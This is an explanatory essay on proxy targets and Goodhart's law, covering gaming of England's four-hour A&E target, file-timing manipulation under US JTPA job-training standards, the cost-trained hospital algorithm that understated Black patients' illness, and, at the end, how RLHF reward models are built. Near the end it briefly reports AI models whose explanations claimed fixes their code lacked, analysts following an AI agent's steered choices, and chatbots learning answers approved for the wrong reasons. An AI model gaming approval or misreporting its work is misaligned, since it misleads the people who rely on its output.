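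The other assumption is that staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry through, because that would make the target look more beneficial than it was. If they had, the patients' characteristics on arrival should also show an unexplained jump before the threshold. There was no such jump in age or arrival by ambulance. The proportion of men and women differed slightly, and the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to hide a health benefit. Staff also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the deadline at any time.

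False entries are an unlikely explanation for the result, partly because altering a recorded time would not prevent a death. Staff who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and a check of the digits suggested that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. The check would not detect careful falsification, but almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points. If altering a few more records had been easy, these hospitals would probably have done it to avoid the criticism and fines.

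### A target that people gamed and that saved lives

The same data contain clear signs of gaming. The target raised the probability that a patient was admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, but Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital. Hospitals seem to have made many of the extra admissions to end the recorded wait. The government still paid for them, and inpatient costs rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, each year of life gained cost about $43,000, just above the top of the range that Britain's health service normally accepts.

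Deaths still fell, most likely because waiting is itself dangerous. When the economists divided patients into 36 groups by diagnosis, deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most. Groups with larger increases in admissions did not have larger falls in deaths. This is a correlation across groups, and the economists do not claim it proves that shorter waits caused the fall in deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a later study of more than five million English patients between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival.

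A crude output target can improve an outcome it does not measure, even while people game it. This seems to depend on whether the output helps to cause the outcome, and on whether the easiest ways to meet the target make use of that causal link. In the emergency department, the easiest way was usually to deal with somebody sooner, whereas in the eye clinic it was to take appointments away from patients the target did not cover.

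The estimate provides little evidence about people outside the target's reach. The method assumes no effect on patients who left within three hours or after 400 minutes, so it would miss any harm to them that the checks did not catch. It also excludes people waiting for ambulances that are stuck outside hospitals, and ward patients whose nurses have to look after placeholder admissions. The 14% is therefore not a fall in all emergency deaths. It also describes what would happen if the deadline were removed while staffing and software stayed the same, not what the target had achieved since 2004. The study neither confirms nor refutes the allegations about rural ambulances.

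### The four-hour standard since 2019

In 2019 NHS England, which runs the service, tried to replace the four-hour target with a broader set of measures, including average time in the department. Its *Clinically-led Review of NHS Access Standards* (2019) describes a trial at 14 hospitals. In early results, stays of more than 12 hours fell faster there than in a control group. The government eventually kept the four-hour target. According to HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, ministers and senior officials thought the new measures were too confusing for patients and for holding the service to account. A study from early 2022 linking long waits to deaths had also alarmed them.

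An HSJ analysis, which Patient Safety Learning reposted as *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es*, found that many trusts were still dealing with large numbers of patients in the last ten minutes before the deadline, even though NHS England had largely stopped enforcing the target. These trusts included several of the best performers. The cause may be habit, or the software and routines that hospitals built around the deadline, which remained in place after the pressure eased.

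The 95% standard formally remains in force, but the service has not met it since 2015, according to a news report that Patient Safety Learning reposted. Hospitals now work to interim targets: 78% by March 2026, 82% in 2026–27, and 85% under the three-year plan that NHS England published in October 2025. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine objected in *NHSE's three-year healthcare plan 'offers no meaningful roadmap' to tackle long waits* (2025) that the plan offered no credible way to end the most dangerous waits.

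The national figure rose from 72.5% in January 2026 to 77.1% in March, just short of the interim target but the best since July 2021, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026). This rise just before the deadline could reflect a short burst of effort, like those of the early 2000s, or the end of winter. In *Health Secretary gives address on NHS performance*, the minister denied that the service's results were "just a March sprint" and told critics to wait for the April figures.

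Since November 2025 NHS England has also published the four-hour figure for individual hospitals. The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* (2025) lists October 2025 results ranging from 29.0% to 96.7%. The top three were an eye hospital and two children's hospitals, so the ranking partly reflects the kind of patients a hospital sees.

In January 2026 a record 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after doctors had decided to admit them, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026). Once a patient has passed four hours, a hospital cannot improve its four-hour figure by shortening the stay, because stays of five hours and 20 hours count as the same failure.

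## Job training in the United States: paying for outcomes

A federal job-training programme in the United States rewarded its local centres according to whether trainees had jobs and what those jobs paid. These measures were much closer to the intended outcome than the English waiting-time targets, which rewarded hospitals for an output. In the late 1980s the government also ran a large randomised experiment at some of the centres. Researchers could therefore compare the figures that earned awards with an independent estimate of what the training achieved, a check that few programmes of this kind have had.

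### How a centre earned an award

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres, which trained poor adults and young people. Centres could largely decide whom to admit and whether to offer them classroom courses, subsidised work at a private firm or help finding a job. The Department of Labor relied on performance standards instead of detailed rules.

*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes the standards in force from 1987 to 1989. The main measures for adults were the share of trainees in work on the day they left the programme, the average wage of those in work, and the centre's spending per trainee in work. From 1988, states could also use measures taken 13 weeks after a trainee left.

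A centre that beat its standards received a larger budget. In 1987 the average award was worth about 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was worth 57%. Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training and could spend the rest on staff pay. There is little evidence that managers paid themselves large bonuses, but they had other reasons to want the money. An award paid for more training for their clients, gave local mayors something to boast about, and was the most precise evidence of competence that a manager could show a future employer.

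The standards differed from centre to centre. For the employment rate, the Department started from the level that three-quarters of centres had exceeded over the previous two years, then used a regression to adjust it for the local economy and the people each centre enrolled. Each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowered the required employment rate by about 0.6 points, and each extra point in the share of trainees on welfare lowered it by nearly 0.3. In Courty and Marschke's worked example, a centre's standard falls from 62.4% to 56.6%, although the listed factors account for only 3.8 of those 5.8 points.

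### Why an outcome level is not an effect

The Act required the Department to measure the "return on investment in human capital", meaning how much the training increased people's earning power. This requires comparing what a trainee earned afterwards with what the same person would have earned without the training. Nobody can observe the second figure, so the Department used only the first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of recently laid-off mechanics find work after a course, and that 75% would have found it without the course. Among people who have been out of work for years, 50% find work after the course and 30% would have found it anyway. The centre scores higher for the mechanics, but it adds only five jobs per hundred mechanics, compared with 20 per hundred of the long-term unemployed. The same problem arises when a company pays a software vendor for each customer query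 the vendor's AI agent resolves, because some customers would have found the answer themselves.

Adjusting the standard makes the comparison between centres fairer, but it does not show how trainees would have done without training. The adjusted standard predicts how an ordinary centre would do with similar trainees in a similar town, and those trainees have been trained too. If the standard is set at a level that about three-quarters of centres usually exceed, about three-quarters would still exceed it even if every course in the country were useless.

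*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) gives practical reasons for settling for levels rather than effects. Estimates of effects are expensive, arrive years too late to help a manager, and lead to disputes about the statistics or about the ethics of random assignment. The experiment at 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. Barnow and Smith say the ideal scheme would reward both the effect on earnings and service to people who are hard to help. They note that such service is relatively easy to measure because it requires only a record of who took part.

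Short-run earnings levels can also mislead because good training may prompt people to continue their education, which lowers their earnings during the weeks the centre measures.

### Choosing the day of measurement

A centre's employment rate at exit depended partly on which day it recorded as a trainee's exit. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how the Department tried to control the choice of date. Under the previous programme, centres could close a trainee's file whenever they liked, and some files stayed open for two or three years after the trainee's last contact. JTPA therefore required centres to close the file of anyone who had gone 90 days without receiving a service.

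Centres learned to choose when to close a trainee's file within the 90 days. They typically closed it at once if the trainee had a job when training ended, and otherwise waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower, on average, if centres had been required to record results on the day training ended.

That may not be gaming, since a caseworker may leave a file open to continue helping someone look for work. But this doesn't easily explain the pattern at the end of the financial year. By then a centre usually had unemployed trainees whose files it could close that year or the next. Centres that were well above their standard, or too far below it to catch up, tended to close these files immediately, because the failures could no longer change that year's award. Centres just above the standard tended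 to hold them over to the next year.

The practice also seems to have made training less effective. Centres that used it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff spending time managing files instead of training. But a badly run centre might both manipulate its figures and train people poorly, so the evidence that centres gamed the date is stronger than the evidence that this harmed training. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), a fuller analysis, also concludes that the practice harmed the programme's true goal.

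Between 1988 and 1992 the Department gradually replaced the exit measures with ones covering the 13 weeks after exit. A longer period should be harder to manipulate, since having a job on a single day no longer counts as success. In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed staff at the centres that had hosted the experiment. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part said that case managers had begun to monitor trainees until the end of the follow-up period. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month, after which all contact stopped.

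Some of this help may have done lasting good, because a person who keeps a job for three months is more likely to keep it for a year. But the centres stopped helping once the measurement was over, so the reform may largely have shifted their attention from the day of exit to a day three months later.

The Department also dropped the measure of cost per employed trainee, because officials came to believe that it discouraged longer courses. At the centre for Cook County, which includes Chicago, managers had passed this incentive on to the organisations they hired to provide training. A provider's past cost per job placement was the most important factor in whether it won another contract. The centre also set its providers much higher targets than the state had set for the centre, which protected the centre if some providers missed theirs.

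Measuring performance by averages created a different weakness. A centre could in principle score best by enrolling only its most promising applicant and leaving the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi responded by reserving part of its award money for centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, the closing chapter of a 2011 book on JTPA, advises designers to expect to make such revisions regularly, because staff keep learning how to exploit each new measure.

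### Who got a place

Centres and the employment office that Campbell described had the same reason to favour people who were easy to place. Heckman and colleagues define this practice, known as cream-skimming, as choosing people for their likely effect on the short-run measures instead of for how much they stand to gain in the long run.

There is some evidence that centres selected applicants who were more likely to find jobs. In Tennessee in 1987, centres placed 70.7% of trainees in jobs. A statistical model predicted a rate of 61.6% if the trainees had been a random sample of eligible people. The centres may not have caused this gap, however, because many eligible people never apply, and those with steady low-paid jobs have little reason to.

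Data from four centres in the experiment allowed researchers to separate these stages. Adults with little schooling were less likely to have heard of the programme, which was mostly not the fault of the staff. But staff had the most influence over the stage between acceptance and enrolment, and there too, accepted applicants were less likely to enrol if they were black, had not finished high school, came from poorer families or had not worked recently.

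The best evidence against cream-skimming comes from only one of more than 600 centres, in Corpus Christi, Texas, where researchers could compare the applicants caseworkers accepted with those they rejected. The caseworkers favoured people with lower expected earnings, apparently because they preferred to help the worst off, even though the awards gave them an incentive to do the opposite.

Many states tried to counter cream-skimming with a second incentive. In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke studied paid centres for enrolling groups such as high-school dropouts or older workers. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that, under enrolment incentives, agencies admitted weaker members of the targeted group, who were less likely to do well on the performance measures. Centres could have earned the payments by enrolling the most employable dropouts, so this finding counts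 in favour of these incentives.

Cream-skimming wastes money if the people who score well gain less from training than others do. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, estimated the gains by comparing the earnings of people who were offered training with the earnings of people who were not, at the median and at every other percentile. The difference at each percentile is the gain for people there only if training doesn't change how people rank by earnings.

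For women, the gain was about $800 over 18 months nearly everywhere between the 20th and 90th percentiles. Below the 20th percentile it was zero, because people there had no earnings with or without training. Whom a centre picked within the middle range therefore made little difference to the total gain, but reserving every place for the bottom fifth would have reduced it considerably. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming reduced the programme's total gain only slightly and that the case against it has to rest on fairness. The Act called for training people who could benefit from it and were most in need of it, but did not specify whom to choose when those were different people.

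### The check against the experiment

The National JTPA Study involved about 20,000 people at 16 centres that volunteered. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months. They surveyed both groups about 18 months after assignment and a random subsample again at about 30 months. Because assignment was random, the difference in the groups' average earnings is an estimate of the programme's effect.

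An experiment gives average effects for groups, not for individuals, since nobody is in both arms. Heckman and colleagues (2011) therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics recorded before assignment, such as race, age, schooling, training centre, time since last job and whether they received welfare. They analysed men and women separately. For each subgroup, they divided the difference in average outcomes between the two arms by the share who enrolled, because roughly four in ten of those offered training never took it up. They also calculated each subgroup's average score on four of the official performance measures.

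The last step was to regress the effects on the scores. If the official measures were good proxies for the programme's effect, training would have helped the highest-scoring subgroups most.

The chapter gives the slope of each regression and the share of variation it explains. The correlation is the square root of that share, with the same sign as the slope. The correlations for the effect on earnings are as follows.

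| Performance measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit | −0.28 | −0.21 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| In work at exit | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.14 | −0.10 |
| In work 13 weeks later | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

There were another 16 regressions for the effect on employment. Across all 32, the strongest correlation was −0.35. Subgroups of women with higher wages at exit tended to have smaller gains in employment over 18 months. This was the only correlation significant at the 5% level, and one or two of 32 tests would be expected to reach that level by chance. In half of the regressions, the measure explained less than 2% of the variation in effects.

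The employment rates worked best as measures for men, with a positive relationship in seven of eight cases, but the relationship was negative for women in seven of eight. Measuring 13 weeks after exit did not generally improve the results, which weakens the case for the reform that replaced the exit measures. Heckman and colleagues describe the overall relationship as "essentially a zero correlation".

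The correlation is weak partly because the estimated effects for subgroups are imprecise. Their standard errors are often more than half as large as the effects, and random error of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero even when the true relationship is strong. The result therefore does not rule out a moderate positive relationship.

Heckman and colleagues found six other studies, four of which reached similar conclusions. One of the four looked at Job Corps, a separate federal programme for young people. It compared centres instead of subgroups, which is closer to what an award scheme does. Centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running did not have systematically larger experimental effects than centres in the bottom third.

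The most favourable study examined a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Every employment and earnings measure rose with the programme's effect on earnings. The trainees were in similar circumstances and received the same kind of training for the same kind of job, so factors unrelated to the training probably made less difference to their results.

The experiment also left some questions about the standards unanswered. If the standards made staff work harder and raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the regressions would not show the gain, because they compare subgroups with each other.

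The regressions could also miss harm, because the standards were already in force when the data were collected. Heckman and colleagues give an example in which classroom training raises one group's earnings by 100 but scores 20 on the performance measure, while help with job search raises earnings by 40 and scores 40. A centre seeking awards gives everyone help with job search, and the group earns 60 less than it would have with classroom training. Data collected afterwards don't show this loss, because nobody takes classroom training any more.

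### Noise and distortion in one model

*Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting* (Cragg, 1995) gives two theoretical explanations for why so few government programmes pay for performance: agencies dislike having their income depend on luck, and an imperfect measure leads them to do things that don't serve the programme.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the second problem in 1991, in what is now called the multitask model. An employee divides limited effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a caseworker might split 40 hours a week between finding vacancies and coaching people. If the centre pays only for placements, each hour of coaching lowers the caseworker's pay, so the caseworker coaches less and spends more time finding vacancies. When the unmeasured task matters enough, a flat salary can be better than any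 bonus.

George Baker's 2002 model combines noise and distortion in a single formula. An agent, here a training centre, chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities, listed in a vector a. The value of these efforts to the principal, here the government, is f·a, where f lists how much a unit of each activity is worth. The government can't observe that value, so it pays a bonus at rate b on a measure equal to g·a plus noise with variance s, where g lists how much a unit of each activity raises the measure. Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, and the agent's risk aversion is r.

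The agent compares the bonus from extra effort, b(g·a), with its cost, and chooses a = bg. Effort therefore follows the measure and not the value. Risk has a cost as well, equal to rb²s/2, because an agent who dislikes risk has to be paid more to accept an uncertain income. What remains for the two parties to share is the surplus:

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2 − rb²s/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best bonus rate and the surplus it produces:

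best b = f·g / (|g|² + rs)

best surplus = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + rs))

Suppose a training centre has two activities, placing people in jobs quickly and building their skills, with f = (3, 4). If the government could observe value directly and without noise, the centre would choose a = (3, 4) and the surplus would be 25/2 = 12.5.

Now suppose the government pays for an output it can count perfectly but that reflects only placement, so g = (5, 0) and s = 0. Then f·g is 15 and |g|² is 25, so the best bonus rate is 0.6. The centre puts 3 units of effort into placement and none into skills. The value is 9 and the effort costs 4.5, leaving a surplus of 4.5 out of a possible 12.5.

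An undistorted outcome measure has g = f, but it is noisy because a trainee's earnings also depend on health, family and the local economy. Its surplus is 625/(2(25 + rs)), which is 12.5 with no noise and falls as rs rises. The outcome measure gives a larger surplus than the perfect count of placements only while rs is below about 44. Above that, the government does better to pay for placements, despite the distortion.

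Cream-skimming, or screening applicants for people who will find work anyway, can be added to the formula as a third activity. Suppose it creates no value, so that f = (3, 4, 0). Screening still raises the level of trainees' earnings, so a measure based on that level might be g = (3, 4, 5). Even with no noise, the surplus is now 625/100 = 6.25, half of what it was. This measure beats the count of placements only if rs is below about 19. An outcome measure that records levels instead of effects can therefore lose much of its advantage over an output measure.

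These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured f for a real training centre. Baker also makes the mild assumption that effort on one activity does not make another harder. The centre in the example neglects skills because nobody pays for them. In Holmström and Milgrom's version, paying for placements would also pull staff away from coaching they would otherwise have done.

Goodhart's law also applies to job placements. Placements and long-run earnings may have moved together for years because a local economic boom raises both. A bonus for placements encourages more effort to place people but does not create a boom, so long-run earnings may not rise along with placements.

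In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke suggest checking whether the link between a measure and the goal changes once an organisation introduces the measure. This is in effect a direct test of Goodhart's law. Their data from a public-sector organisation were consistent with distortion.

Under the formula, the bonus should be close to zero if the measure is bad enough. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that performance-based contracts for welfare and employment services may raise measured results but often bring distortions. They also report that some governments, having reached the same conclusion from experience, have gone back to paying providers a fixed sum or running the services themselves.

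### What training providers report now

Congress replaced JTPA in 1998 and replaced its successor with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) in 2014. WIOA has six main measures: employment in the second quarter after a participant leaves, employment in the fourth quarter, median earnings in the second quarter, qualifications gained, progress in skills during training, and how well the programme serves employers. Employment and earnings are measured later than under JTPA, which makes it harder for programmes to improve their results by choosing when participants leave. These measures still record levels of employment and earnings, rather than how much the programme raised them.

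The law also adjusts expected results for the people served and for economic conditions. The Department of Labor (2024) uses statistical models that include unemployment, the mix of local industries and average wages. The department notes that WIOA participants earn less than the workforce as a whole, probably because they are harder to serve. When it revised an earlier version, it looked at whether the model performed better with economic data from when participants left the program or from a later date.

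A better prediction makes the standard fairer to a centre in a depressed town and reduces the reward for turning away people with poor prospects. These advantages don't mean that centres now admit different people or that trainees gain more. The closest evidence, from the old programme, is discouraging. One of the six earlier studies used the JTPA experiment to compare programme effects with regression-adjusted earnings and hours, and found at best a weak relationship.

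The figures also depend on which participants a programme counts. For 2025, Job Corps limited seven of its own measures, including job placement and earnings, to graduates. The measures had previously included people who left without graduating. Under the new rule, a centre whose struggling students drop out could report a higher placement rate than one that keeps such students. The WIOA definition requires Job Corps to count everyone who completed the first stage or stayed at least 60 days. Job Corps plans to use that broader measure to identify its weakest centres from the 2026 programme year.

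States also use these measures to decide which courses remain eligible for public money, and some courses have very few trainees. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Continuing Eligibility Data* for 2025 lists a truck-driving course that passed one of its two measures. Of its 19 former trainees, 11 had jobs in the second quarter and nine in the fourth. The same school's course for school-bus drivers had only one trainee, and it passed both measures with a 100% employment rate.

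## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A proxy can diverge from the intended outcome even when nobody manipulates it. Many American hospitals used software to find patients with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the software predicted cost accurately but understated how ill Black patients were. This gap was already present in the spending data from which the software learned.

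### Ranking patients by predicted spending

Hospitals used the software to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals want to give it to those who will benefit most. They cannot observe that benefit directly, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and try to predict those needs instead.

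The software's inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label, the quantity that a model is trained to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

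Spending was a reasonable choice of label. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, insurers already record what that care costs, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The rest of the industry made the same choice. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that relied on that evaluation would have looked for the best predictor of cost, so the evaluation could not expose the problem. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

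### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They tested whether the score was calibrated across the two groups, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score later had the same average result.

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same health care costs. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the software against cost, the quantity it was trained to predict, would have found little sign of racial bias.

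Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same algorithm scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores.

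Both results can hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. In an invented example, if each condition led to $2,500 of spending for a White patient and $2,000 for a Black patient, a correct prediction of $10,000 would mean four conditions for the White patient and five for the Black patient. Predicting cost more accurately would therefore not close this gap.

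The researchers could not say exactly why spending differed, but cited two likely reasons. Poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of problems with transport, work or childcare. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or a lack of trust. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients also generated less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery but more on emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with poorer access to routine care.

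### How the list of patients would change

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a ranking with no racial gap in illness. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those identified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

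No hospital could have achieved this figure, the study's best known, by buying better software, because the simulation used the illnesses that doctors recorded during the year in question, which a hospital cannot know when it selects patients. The figure also describes automatic identification, whereas the final decision involved doctors and eligibility rules.

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models, without race as an input, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

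| Label | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected under the new label accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but almost as much of its avoidable spending. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money had reason to doubt total cost as a label, because care management works mostly by preventing emergencies and increases spending on primary care.

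Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores. The study reports a small improvement by doctors, but its test gives no good evidence of one (p = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

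### The correction with the vendor

The researchers then contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried to correct the problem by replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

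This is a large improvement, and it required no new kind of algorithm. But the improvement is in a statistic calculated from past records, so it does not show that any patient received better care. The 2019 paper describes a wider rollout only as a goal. The test also somewhat favoured the new label, since a model trained partly on recorded illness should do better when researchers judge it by recorded illness.

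Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) located the errors more precisely in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using the synthetic dataset that the original researchers had released in place of confidential records. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of illness, which was almost exactly right on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few conditions for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and too many for everyone else.

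That group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score understated illness in very sick people of both races. The rest was a difference between similar patients. Within the group, the score still understated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients.

Modenesi and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict cost or illness. Training on illness reduced the overall racial gap by 0.47 of a condition, leaving 0.13. The cost model had also overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 of a condition, an error that a check on race alone would have missed. Training on illness removed it. The synthetic data are modeled on records from the original hospital, so these results are weaker support than a replication elsewhere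 would be.

### Choosing what a model predicts

Collecting more data would not have corrected the cost label, because its errors were systematic rather than random. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) warns that when a proxy label differs from the true label in non-random ways, a model that predicts the proxy well may still predict the true one poorly.

Removing race from the inputs did not help, because the disparity was in the label. I therefore think the most useful check is to compare a model's scores, separately for each group that might be affected, with a measure of the intended outcome that the developer did not use for training. The commercial algorithm failed this check on illness, although it passed the same comparison with cost.

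*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes comparing labels in advance by measuring how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among patients ranked as high-risk, the measure differed between Black and White patients when the label was total or avoidable cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant, which agrees with the original study. But differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a label that appears fair for high-risk patients may not be fair for the rest.

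### The better label is still a proxy

A chronic condition appears in the records only if a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at equal scores was probably larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured. Their main finding still holds, but the correction may be less complete than the 84% figure suggests, because both the new label and the test rely on diagnoses. As Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge, an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

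*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes, based on age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of having the disease for every group, and the error was especially large for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

The blood tests in the 2019 study are valuable because physical measurements depend less on a doctor's judgment, but results are missing for patients when nobody ordered the test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from heart tracings, describes how selective observation can make a weakly predictive signal look more predictive among the selected patients. Instruments can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that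 pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups.

Even with a perfect measure of illness, the original assumption that extra nursing helps the sickest patients most would still be untested. It may help other patients more, just as the trainees with the highest earnings were not the ones who gained most from training.

Once a programme is running, if a nurse keeps a patient out of hospital, that patient's later records look healthier, and a model trained on them may rank similar patients as needing less help. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind on their health measures, but the risk is greater when a developer retrains a model after years of use.

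*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether AI systems address this problem when asked to write prediction models. One solution is to train only on people who did not receive the programme. This works if the data include every factor that affected both enrolment and later health, and if some patients of every relevant kind did not receive the programme. In the healthcare task, none of the six models tested in August 2026 took an appropriate approach without guidance. Five newer models did so in 2% of responses, while 40% of their responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, nearly all the code was appropriate.

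Zhang and Coston's experiment did not test whether AI systems choose good proxies, such as illness rather than cost, but they cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. If hospital analysts follow their AI assistants as often, an assistant's default choice of label could determine who gets care.

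### Regulation since the study

American regulators responded to the risk of biased medical software but have recently withdrawn some of their requirements. A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covers discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care (Federal Register, 2024). Healthcare organisations must make reasonable efforts both to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them (text reproduced by CustomsMobile, 2024).

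The 2024 rule's duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it would probably have covered the algorithm in the 2019 study, which used age and sex. The bias in that algorithm came from its label, so a similar tool that used only past spending could have the same flaw, yet the duty might not cover it. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but according to HHS (2026) the judgment concerned the provisions on gender identity.

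In 2026 HHS also stopped using disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. Disparate impact refers to a practice's unequal effects on different groups, intended or not. A cost-trained algorithm would be more likely to fail a disparate-impact test than a test that requires proof of intent, since its developer had left race out.

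Disclosure rules have also weakened. An earlier federal rule required developers of certified predictive tools to tell users how to use a tool and what its known risks were, Healthcare Dive reported. A rule published on 28 October 2026 removes the disclosure requirements for decision-support tools and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive ones, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers that they may still have duties under customer contracts, medical-device regulation and nondiscrimination law. Hospitals can still ask a vendor what its score was trained to predict, but they may now need a contract that entitles them to an answer.

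## Approval ratings used to train and rank chatbots

Chatbot developers want accurate, useful answers, but checking an answer properly takes time and often an expert. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is much easier. Developers use these preferences as a label, much as the developer of the hospital software used cost. They predict the label, as the hospital software did, but they also train the chatbot to give answers that score well on that prediction. The chatbot produces a huge number of answers during training, so it is likely to find some that people approve of for the wrong reasons.

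### How ratings become a training reward

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot answers each of many prompts several times, and human raters compare pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives every answer a score, and its training adjusts the scores to fit this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

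probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. A one-point lead for the first answer raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The model can score millions of answers that no person will read.

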